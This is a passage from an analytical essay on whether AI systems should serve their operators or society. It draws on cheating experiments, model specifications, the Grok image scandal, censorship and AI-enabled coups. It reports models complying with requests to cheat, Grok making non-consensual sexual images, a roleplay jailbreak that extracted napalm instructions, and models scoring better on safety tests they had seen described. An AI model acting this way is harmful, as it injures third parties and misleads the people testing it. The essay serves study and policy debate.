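Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a language model. Participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and they did not request significantly more cheating from machines than from people. When the instructions asked for full cheating, about half of the human agents refused, even though obeying would have earned them money. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.3 did so 79 per cent of the time.

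The researchers repeated the test with a tax-reporting task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income and paid 35 per cent of the declared amount to the Red Cross. Across both tasks, human agents obeyed roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating. Machines obeyed about 95 per cent in the die-roll task and about 60 per cent in the tax task, perhaps because tax evasion is a more familiar kind of wrongdoing.

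They also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. One was a general reminder about fairness and integrity, one said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and one flatly prohibited it. They placed each warning either in the standing instructions that a business would write or at the end of the user's message. GPT-4 usually refused to cheat after any of them. The other three models still cheated more often than not in the die-roll task, unless the flat prohibition came at the end of the user's message. That safeguard would be awkward to use, since someone would have to write a separate prohibition for every kind of task and attach it to messages from people who want to cheat.

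All four models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The stakes were also tiny, and only the researchers lost money from the die rolls. A person who would cheat a university out of 25 cents may not ask an AI system to steal from a pensioner. But the difference between human and machine agents was large and appeared in both tasks.

The results support both approaches. They suggest that governments or companies should avoid controls like the profit dial, a rule that would apply to product designers. They also suggest that replacing human agents removes a check that existed without legislation. If 100 people ask for full cheating and human agents carry out 40 of the requests, machines that carry out 95 will more than double the cheating. Easier delegation could also lead to more requests.

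Developers can't count on customers to demand honest machines. In a supplementary study, participants who could choose an agent after seeing its past reports preferred dishonest ones. They were also more likely to choose a fully dishonest agent if it was a machine. These results are modest evidence for O'Keefe and colleagues' prediction that a market for AI henchmen will emerge unless someone intervenes.

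### How two developers rank instructions

Some developers already build norms into their models and publish them in a model specification, a document on how an AI system should behave and whose instructions it should follow. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, "operator" means a business that builds a product on Claude, a narrower sense than Korinek and Balwit's. Claude is meant to trust Anthropic most, then operators, then users, but the order isn't strict. An operator can limit what Claude does for users, for example, but can't turn Claude against their basic interests. Claude may also refuse if Anthropic asks for something seriously unethical.

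The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* relies on a "chain of command". In an earlier version, OpenAI's own rules came first, then the instructions of developers who build on its models, then those of users, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*. OpenAI says the document is meant to give developers and users useful models, prevent serious harm to users or others, and protect the company from legal and reputational damage.

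| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Whose instructions rank first? | Anthropic's, then those of businesses, then users', with exceptions | OpenAI's, then developers', then users' |
| What does the AI owe third parties? | Honesty and consideration, though it doesn't represent them | No serious harm, as OpenAI's rules define it |
| When should it refuse? | When the likely harm outweighs the benefit, and always for a few extreme acts | Mainly when a request conflicts with a higher-ranking rule |

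The documents differ most over what the model itself should care about. Anthropic wants Claude to have good values and use judgment. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously.

Korinek and Balwit worried that someone who acts for society's good may be mistaken about what society wants. OpenAI's approach avoids this danger, but a chain of command works only as well as its top-level rules, which are incomplete for the same reasons that contracts are. When Dana asks her assistant to leave the gearbox fault out of her advert, a model that follows a chain of command protects Omar if OpenAI or the website thought of such cases. A model that weighs Omar's interests could protect him even if they hadn't, but it might also refuse Dana something harmless, which neither she nor the website could have predicted.

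A specification also describes how the developer intends the model to behave, which may differ from how it actually behaves. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models do not yet fully reflect its specification.

### Grok and the people in the pictures

An AI system can serve its users at third parties' expense. In early 2026, users of X asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok often did so and posted the pictures publicly. Some of the images showed children.

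The women in the photographs were neither operators nor users, and they had not agreed to anything. Many learned of the images only after strangers had seen them. Under the four-party account, this counts as favouring the user at society's expense. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, social alignment clearly failed. Direct alignment is harder to judge, because xAI ran both the chatbot and the platform and could have blocked such requests from the start.

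Many countries already had laws against sharing sexual images of people without their consent. Those laws bind the user who asks for the image, but the police enforce them slowly, against one offender at a time, and a chatbot can produce thousands of images during a single investigation. The offender may also be anonymous or abroad.

The quickest responses therefore targeted the company. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations. xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, so fewer people could make the pictures, but this did not protect the people in them. It then announced that it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. This change built a norm into the system, although xAI made it only under pressure and after the harm had occurred.

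The European Union then amended its AI Act to ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. Formally, the ban binds people and companies, because the Act regulates those who supply or use AI systems. But a supplier can hardly comply just by telling users not to make the images, so it has to build the limit into the system itself.

This combination suits the case well because society agrees almost completely that strangers should not make such pictures, an inspector can test whether a system will produce them, and a single supplier can stop what millions of users might ask for. Few other harms in this debate meet all three conditions. Polarization meets none of them, since people disagree about which political posts do harm, no single answer from a system reveals the problem, and many companies contribute to it.

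### What a model can't see

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that developers can't make a model safe by looking at the model alone, because whether an output does harm depends on its context. A bank and a fraudster could both ask for a friendly email that invites customers to check their account. The harmful part is the link, which the fraudster adds later. They compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can misuse. They would put more of the defences elsewhere, such as in the email services and browsers that already block fraudulent messages and sites.

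Korinek accepts much of this. Anderljung and Korinek write that telling harmful from beneficial use may depend on context that the developer can't see.

Building norms into the AI can make it refuse many honest people. Suppose a model receives a hypothetical million requests for business emails, 1,000 of them from fraudsters. Its developer trains it to refuse suspicious requests, and it refuses 90 per cent of those from fraudsters and 1 per cent of the rest. It then refuses 900 requests from fraudsters and 9,990 from honest people, so about 92 per cent of its refusals are mistakes. The fraudsters it refuses can still rephrase their requests or write the emails themselves.

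People can also remove or evade the norms developers build in. In 2023, a user got ChatGPT to explain how to make napalm by asking it to play his late grandmother telling a bedtime story. Anderljung and Korinek also cite a study in which researchers spent less than $200 to remove the safety filters from a model Meta had released for anyone to download. Built-in norms work in such models only as long as whoever runs the model wants to keep them.

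An inspector also cannot easily confirm that a norm has been built into a model. Großmann cites a proof that for some language models, no efficient filter can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. He also cites an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of safety tests refused harmful requests more often in those tests, which suggests that a good score may partly reflect familiarity with the tests. Proofs of this kind concern the worst case, and a regulator might still learn a lot from ordinary testing. But they weaken any plan that requires a developer to prove once, before release, that an agent will always follow the law.

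These objections are stronger against relying on the model alone than against building in norms as one of several protections, since a protection can be worth having even if it doesn't prevent every misuse. Some requests, such as those for sexual images of children, are also harmful in almost any context. In the Grok case, the model had no way to tell whether the woman in the photograph had consented, but it could have refused unless there was good reason to think she had. That would have been a small inconvenience to honest users.

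AI agents also have more context than chatbots do. A chatbot that drafts one email has no information about where it will go. An agent that buys a list of pensioners' addresses, copies a bank's website and sends 10,000 messages has most of the context the chatbot lacked. A fraudster can split the job between several agents so that none of them has the full context, but this takes effort and leaves more traces. As people delegate longer tasks, the argument from missing context should weaken somewhat, though it won't disappear.

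### The same methods in a censor's hands

A different objection is that building norms into AI systems might work too well. Großmann, Ball and Hackemann argued in 2026 that alignment methods can also enable censorship and manipulation. The methods don't depend on which norm is being taught. A developer who can train a model to refuse to write a fraudster's letters can use much the same methods to make it refuse questions about a massacre or describe the ruling party a little more warmly than its rivals.

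A censor who works through a widely used model doesn't have to rely on editors or officials, who might look the other way, and can reach every conversation people have with it at once. The censorship may also be hard to notice. A newspaper reader might see a blank space where an article had been, but someone who gets a slightly slanted answer has nothing to compare it with.

One reply is that leaving useful norms out of AI systems wouldn't protect anyone from this, because the methods already exist and a government that wants a censored model can order one whether or not other developers train theirs to refuse fraud. Placing the norms on operators wouldn't prevent it either, since the same government can punish companies whose models discuss the massacre. The reply is right about governments that already censor, but it is less reassuring about a freer country, where a law requiring models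 to refuse fraud would create inspectors, tests and penalties that a later government could use for other purposes.

Law-following AI has the same weakness if the law requires censorship. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to obey constitutional law as well as criminal law. In a country with strong protections for speech, an agent working for the government should therefore refuse an unlawful order to silence critics.

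Developers could reduce the danger by keeping the list of built-in prohibitions short and by making models refuse openly instead of quietly giving a worse answer. A user who knows a model has refused can look elsewhere. Publishing the specification also helps, because journalists and researchers can compare a model's answers with the rules it is supposed to follow, but none of these measures gives the public a vote on the rules.

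## Does the split hide who has the power to define society's interest?

A developer that publishes the rules for its models lets outsiders see what it has decided, but the developer still makes the decisions. Critics worry that talk of "society's goals" draws attention away from this. Three of their complaints apply to Korinek and Balwit's division:

- It treats society as a single principal, although people disagree and nobody listens to some of them.
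- It takes the operator's position for granted, so the question of who should own or control powerful AI systems never comes up.
- It calls harm an externality, which makes a violation of someone's rights look like a cost.

Korinek and Balwit address the distinction by name, but most of these critics were writing about AI safety, governance or alignment in general. The AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri published her article in *Nature* in 2020, before Korinek introduced the distinction. Großmann rejects the idea that alignment is a problem one can solve. Some of the criticisms therefore apply to only part of what Korinek and Balwit say, or to none of it.

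### Who speaks for society?

Korinek and Balwit ask AI systems to respect only the rankings of options that nearly everyone accepts, and they don't claim that society agrees about everything. But nearly everyone can accept something that badly hurts a few people.

Suppose a town of 1,000 adults uses an AI system to catch benefit fraud. When the system flags someone, it stops her payments until she proves her innocence. The 950 residents who don't claim benefits approve, because the system saves each of them $10 a year in tax. The 50 claimants oppose it, because mistaken suspensions cost them an average of $400 a year each. If agreement among 95 per cent of people is enough to count as society's preference, the system is socially aligned by Korinek and Balwit's definition.

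The standard that lets society condemn discrimination despite a few objections also lets the town overrule the claimants, because it depends only on how many people object, not on how much they stand to lose. Requiring unanimity would protect the claimants only if someone asked them. If the town surveys residents by post and misses 30 claimants who have no fixed address, approval appears to rise from 95 to 98 per cent.

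In *Bringing Communities In, Achieving AI for All*, Parthasarathy and Katzman (2024) argue that the people with the most at stake should help set the agenda for governing AI. They think leaving that agenda to governments and companies reinforces the power of a few well-connected businesses, and that these institutions' past measures did little for marginalized people. The research institute Data & Society (2023) likewise wants affected people's concerns to determine how evaluators test AI systems. For example, the officials in charge of the town's system might count the frauds it catches, while a claimant would be more likely to ask how long it takes to get her money back after a mistake.

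The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, made a related argument in *Science* in 2023. They opposed a narrow technical approach to AI safety, according to *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, a summary from Lazar's research group. They wanted more work on the larger systems of people and institutions that AI is part of. In the town, a technical test might measure how often the fraud detector is wrong, while a sociotechnical one would also check whether a claimant can reach an official with the authority to overrule it.

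This objection applies more strongly to research that addresses only direct alignment than to Korinek and Balwit, who say social alignment needs governance as well as engineering. But it does apply to them if "governance" means that experts and officials work out what society wants without involving the people affected. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a November 2023 workshop, co-hosted by Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, as an attempt to bring safety researchers together with people who study fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. The McCoy Center notes that community advocacy groups are missing from much of the work on AI safety.

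A 2025 paper also titled *Position*, which cites Kalluri among others on the public's exclusion from AI governance, proposes a "right to AI" that would let citizens help decide what a system is for and how it uses data. It describes four levels of citizen involvement. Existing proposals would let someone demand an explanation of an automated decision or contest it. A claimant whose payments were stopped could use a right to contest the decision to get them back, while a right to AI would let her argue that the system should never stop anyone's payments before a human has looked at the case.

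Involving the people affected doesn't settle what the town should do. The claimants may disagree with one another, since honest claimants also suffer when fraud discredits the benefit. An advocacy group may not represent claimants well. Fraudsters and the company that sells the system also have a lot at stake, so a large stake can't always be a reason to let someone decide, even though it is a good reason to listen to her.

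Many choices never reach public debate because they look technical. Großmann describes a 2016 project that removed gender stereotypes from the word associations a computer had learned. The researchers removed the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". Few people would object to those choices, but they required a judgment about which associations are harmful, and that judgment is harder for other words. If most nurses in a country are women, for example, people could reasonably disagree about whether a link between "nurse" and "female" is a stereotype or a fact.

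### Can voters correct the mistakes?

Korinek and Balwit anticipated part of this criticism. They see a significant risk of a mistaken altruist becoming a dictator wherever no democratic process can correct her, and they treat working out what society's preferences ought to be as a central theme of AI governance. They therefore do not ask anyone to trust a developer who claims to know what society wants.

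But democracy corrects some mistakes better than others. Voters can remove a council whose AI system annoys most of them, but they have little reason to remove one whose system harms 50 claimants and saves everyone else money. Courts may protect the claimants better than elections do, if the law gives them grounds to sue. People in other countries can't vote on a system that affects them, and there is no world electorate to correct mistakes about what humanity wants.

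Korinek and Balwit appeal to democracy, so they can't fairly be accused of forgetting about politics. But critics can still object that "society" can mean whoever already has influence, since the same people may also have most of the influence over the democratic process.

### Principles that everyone could accept

Gabriel has spent several years on a different answer, which starts from fair principles instead of existing agreement. His 2020 paper considered three ways of finding such principles:

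- Look for principles, such as human rights, that people with different moral outlooks already share.
- Ask which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Rawls called this choosing behind a veil of ignorance.
- Combine people's actual views, for example by voting.

The veil of ignorance would help the claimants. A resident who didn't know whether she claimed benefits would have a 5 per cent chance of losing $400 and a 95 per cent chance of gaining $10. She would lose $10.50 on average, so she would reject the system even if she cared only about herself.

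*A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) describes alignment as the fair treatment of claims. An AI system's principles, on this account, should come from a fair process and may vary with the context. The paper rejects the idea that a system should simply follow people's intentions, as well as the popular formula that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. According to the abstract, both approaches give too little guidance when a system deals with several parties, and both rest on the wrong kind of justification.

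The assistant that helped Dana sell her car to Omar is an example. Telling it to be helpful and harmless doesn't specify how much it may help Dana at Omar's expense. If Omar asks why the assistant hid the gearbox fault, "because Dana wanted it to" explains what happened but gives him no reason to accept it. A fair process might produce the principle that a seller's assistant must disclose serious faults but may keep quiet about how badly the seller needs the money. Omar might wish he had known about Dana's finances, but he could accept the principle because it would protect him when he sold a car himself.

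Gabriel and Keeling improve on Korinek and Balwit's account in one respect, by offering guidance where people are in conflict. They look for principles that people could justify to one another, which may exist even when people want different things.

### What counts as a fair process?

Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming that there is one correct set of values, but his objection to relying on a fair process still applies, because someone has to define one. The town shows how much can depend on the definition. Each of these rules is fair in some sense:

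| Rule | Why it might be fair | What happens to the fraud system |
|---|---|---|
| A majority decides. | Everyone has an equal vote. | The town keeps it, by 950 votes to 50. |
| The town adds up gains and losses. | A large loss counts for more than a small gain. | The town scraps it, because the claimants lose $20,000 and everyone else gains $9,500. |
| Nobody may lose more than $100 without agreeing to it. | A few people don't have to pay for everyone else's benefit. | The town scraps it, unless the claimants agree. |

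Residents who can work out these results will probably call the rule that favours them the fair one.

Treating claims fairly can itself mean different things. AI & Humanity Lab's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk that builds on Gabriel's 2020 paper, follows the philosopher John Broome, who held that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. It argues for adding randomness to some automated decisions. Suppose two students, with claims of strength 60 and 40, want the last place on a course. An ordinary ranking system always gives the place to the stronger candidate. If ten colleges use the same system and face the same choice, all ten reject the other student, although her claim is only a little weaker. A lottery that gave her a 40 per cent chance at each college would almost certainly get her at least one offer.

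Some people will find the lottery fairer, while others will think it unfair to turn away the better candidate on a random draw. Both sides accept that the students' claims matter, so a college told to treat claims fairly still wouldn't know which system to use.

Still, moving the dispute to the choice of process can be useful. People who will never agree about religion often agree that a judge shouldn't hear her own brother's case. They can also agree on a procedure before they know whom it will favour, and may be able to rule out the worst procedures without agreeing on the best. For example, a town that leaves the claimants out of its survey has not used a fair process by any plausible definition. The objection shows that a fair process needs its own defence, but not that every process is equally arbitrary.

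*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that even a useful and correct outcome is unjust if the process behind it was unfair. But a fair process can still produce an unjust outcome. The town could hold an honest debate, give every claimant time to speak, and then vote to stop the payments. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel argues that where egalitarian norms of justice apply, AI systems must be open to public justification, support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off. These requirements go beyond fair procedure and would protect the claimants from the vote, but someone would have to decide which rights and outcomes the voters cannot override.

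### Asking a thousand people

Developers have experimented with asking the public directly. In 2023 Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth persuaded Anthropic to help them run an "alignment assembly". According to TIME, 1,000 ordinary people wrote a list of values for an ideal AI assistant, discussing discrimination, how far an assistant should value the common good, and how "toxic" its language could be. Anthropic's researchers then tested whether these values could govern its chatbot, Claude. The method became known as Collective Constitutional AI.

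The assembly gave people outside Anthropic a say in the content of the rules, which is more than most chatbot users get. It also made differences of opinion easier to see than private feedback from raters does, because anyone can compare a public list of values with the company's own. But Anthropic still trained the model, ran the tests and decided what to do with the results, and the participants could only advise it.

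A random sample of 1,000 people can usually estimate the share of the public that holds a view to within about three percentage points, but it can miss small groups entirely. If one person in 1,000 belongs to a particular minority, the sample has a 37 per cent chance of including none of its members. An AI system used by hundreds of millions of people could affect hundreds of thousands of people in such a group. Organizers can invite extra members of small groups, but they first have to know which groups to look for.

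An assembly also ends before people have finished discovering what a rule means in practice. Citizens can challenge their country's constitution through lawsuits or civil disobedience, and the McCoy Center's account of the 2023 workshop raises the question of what could keep people similarly engaged with the rules developers use to train AI systems. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford suggested at the workshop that more transparency about the whole development process would help, because outsiders need to know where they could usefully intervene. Those places include the list of values, but also the company's choice of training data, its tests and its decisions about which failures to fix before release.

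TIME reports that Huang and Siddarth want new methods of governance, but not if these only strengthen the companies that are amassing wealth and power. A company could consult the public about its chatbot's manners to make its control of the chatbot seem more legitimate, without giving up any control.

### Should this operator be in charge at all?

An AI system can be directly aligned with any operator, no matter how that operator came to control it. A dictator's surveillance system and a hospital's scheduling software can both be perfectly aligned in this sense. Calling the dictator's system aligned doesn't endorse him, but the definition gives no reason to ask why he is the operator.

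*AI Doesn't Threaten Humanity. Its Owners Do*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, argues that people should direct their worries at AI's owners. It says that companies and states use AI to invade people's privacy and manipulate them for gain, and that the same technology could benefit everyone if its owners used it differently.

Korinek and Balwit consider a different owner only in their idealized case, where society itself runs the AI system. Their practical measures, such as bans and taxes, all constrain whoever is already in charge. A society could also break up a company, buy it, or give users seats on its board. These steps change who the operator is, and the framework could include them without changing its definitions.

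Ownership matters more as AI systems become more capable, because they could replace the human cooperation that power has always depended on. A president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers to guard the buildings, officials to sign the orders and engineers to shut down the networks. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI systems loyal to a few people could remove that need.

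Suppose a plot needs 20 people, and each has a 90 per cent chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 go along is only 12 per cent. If loyal AI systems can do the work of 18 of them, the chance rises to 81 per cent. Real people don't decide independently, since a soldier is more likely to refuse after seeing others refuse. Loyal AI systems also help the plotters here, because they never refuse, so refusal can't spread among them.

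Limits on who may use such a system wouldn't solve the problem if it obeyed the head of government. She could tell it to ignore the limits, and other people would have to stop her, even though the system had made her much stronger than they were. Several rival operators might keep one another in check, but they might also go to war.

The risk that somebody misuses an obedient AI also lasts longer than the risk that an AI disobeys. The risk of disobedience should fall once researchers know how to make systems obey. The risk of misuse remains for as long as the system exists, because its operators can change their minds and will eventually hand it over to others. If the chance of a catastrophic abuse were 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one over a century would be about 63 per cent.

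### AI that nobody commands

A radical response is to build highly capable AI systems that don't try to do what any particular person wants. Such a system would respect human rights, help people meet their needs and resist anyone who tried to take it over. People would live in a kind of symbiosis with it, as they do with institutions that outlast their members. Universities, for example, have norms that help them resist politicians who want convenient findings, and a constitutional court can rule against the government that appointed its judges. Companies could still own such systems and profit from them under public supervision, as they do with electricity networks in some countries.

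Building AI that disobeys would-be dictators would, in Korinek and Balwit's terms, mean deliberately giving up direct alignment for social alignment. It would make a coup harder, but a system that resists takeover may also resist correction, so people might be unable to fix a mistake in its values. It is also hard to tell a system that disobeys only would-be dictators from one that will disobey everyone once it can.

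*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, a forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), considers a system that values democracy and protects it even against the system's developers. A small group would still control how the system is trained. The post suggests that laws could require developers to make their training public and open to audit, and to steer the system towards valuing liberal democracy. These laws would have to take effect before the developers were powerful enough to ignore them. The post admits that nobody knows how such laws would work or how a government would enforce them.

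Korinek and Balwit's warning about altruists applies here too. If the developers misunderstood what society wants, or if society later changed its mind, they would have built a permanent dictator. The proposal works best for a few principles people are confident they will always want, such as regular elections, and worst for anything they may want to revise.

### Does naming the operator expose power?

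One can also defend the two-level split as a way to show who has power. A company that says its AI system is "aligned with human values" invites people to think that it serves everyone. If the company has to say that the system is aligned with its operator, people will ask who the operator is and what it wants, although the split itself doesn't answer those questions.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) give some support to this defence in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, although they are writing about control in general. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then achieve them reliably. They point out that control is always relative to a particular person or group and to a particular level. Saying that "humans" control an AI system therefore leaves out which humans, and which of its goals they can change.

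For example, the town council can decide each day which suspected frauds to investigate, while the company that sells the system decides how its next version will define suspicion. The claimants can't change either decision, so they would lack control even if the system happened to treat them well.

Naming the operator helps only if it identifies the right party. If people call the council the operator, they may blame it for a definition that the company wrote.

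Suppose a defence ministry licenses an AI model from a company whose terms forbid mass surveillance of the country's own citizens. The ministry demands that the company drop this limit, arguing that the surveillance is legal and that an elected government should decide how to defend the country. The company refuses. A model that declines to carry out the surveillance is directly aligned if the company is its operator, but not if the ministry is.

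Social alignment doesn't settle the dispute either, because both sides claim to speak for society. The ministry answers to voters, but they may never have voted on mass surveillance, and the law may fail to address it only because nobody foresaw what AI could do. The company answers to its owners, so the public can't remove its managers if they later forbid something most citizens want. The two-level split makes this conflict clear, but resolving it requires a view about who has legitimate authority. A decision reached through public debate and a vote in the legislature would have a better claim to represent society than a privately negotiated contract, though the citizens most likely to be watched might still lose the vote.

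### When a cost is also a wrong

Korinek and Balwit's list of externalities includes surveillance, deception and discrimination along with lower wages. An economist can treat all of these as costs that the operator fails to consider. Someone who believes in rights will say that discrimination differs in kind from a fall in wages, because the victim has a right not to suffer it at all.

The wording matters because an effect stops being an externality once the victims receive compensation. Suppose a bank's AI system turns away black applicants, and the bank sends each of them enough money to cover the financial loss. Under the literal definition, the externality has disappeared, but the bank has still wronged the applicants.

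Privacy raises a similar difficulty. Korinek and Balwit say in a footnote that taxing a harm and paying the revenue to its victims, as they suggest for tracking, is equivalent to letting those people charge a fee themselves. But this is true only if the government knows everyone's price. Suppose a company earns $50 a year by tracking Leila, and she wouldn't agree to it for less than $80. Under the tax, the government decides what her privacy is worth. If it sets the tax at $40 because the average person would accept that, the company pays it and tracks her. If Leila could set the fee herself, she would ask for $80 and the company would leave her alone.

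Some political philosophers go further and object to power even when nobody has misused it. In the republican tradition, a person is dominated if someone else can interfere in her life at will, even if he never does, so even a slave with a kind master is dominated. Suppose an online marketplace uses an AI system that can remove any shop without giving a reason but has never removed one unfairly. The shopkeepers have suffered no loss that an economist could measure, so there is no externality to tax. But they still depend on the marketplace's goodwill, and a right of appeal would make them freer even if nobody ever used it.

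Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three ways AI systems could disempower people. They could exercise power over people, make people less able to get what they want, or take over the main role in deciding humanity's future. Only the second necessarily makes anyone materially worse off. Bales is concerned with AI systems that take power themselves, but the distinction also applies to a small group of people who rule through obedient AI systems. Such a group might make everyone else richer and still give them no say in what happens next.

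Korinek and Balwit have a partial reply. They value the freedoms of an open society for their own sake, and their framework allows a government to forbid discrimination rather than put a price on it. But in their account, a right guides AI systems because society agrees on it. If nearly everyone stopped objecting to discrimination against some group, the norm would drop out of the partial ordering, and a system that discriminated could be socially aligned. Someone who believes in human rights would say that the group still had its rights and that society was violating them.

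Describing harms as costs also has advantages. Rights can't settle every conflict, because almost everything people do affects somebody. A right never to breathe anyone else's exhaust fumes would ban nearly every car, whereas a tax can reduce the fumes without stopping ambulances. Counting costs can also protect people whom a vote would ignore. The fraud system's total losses exceeded its total gains, although 95 per cent of the town approved of it. If the system had saved everyone except the claimants $30 each instead of $10, the gains would have exceeded the losses, and the claimants would have needed a right to protect them.
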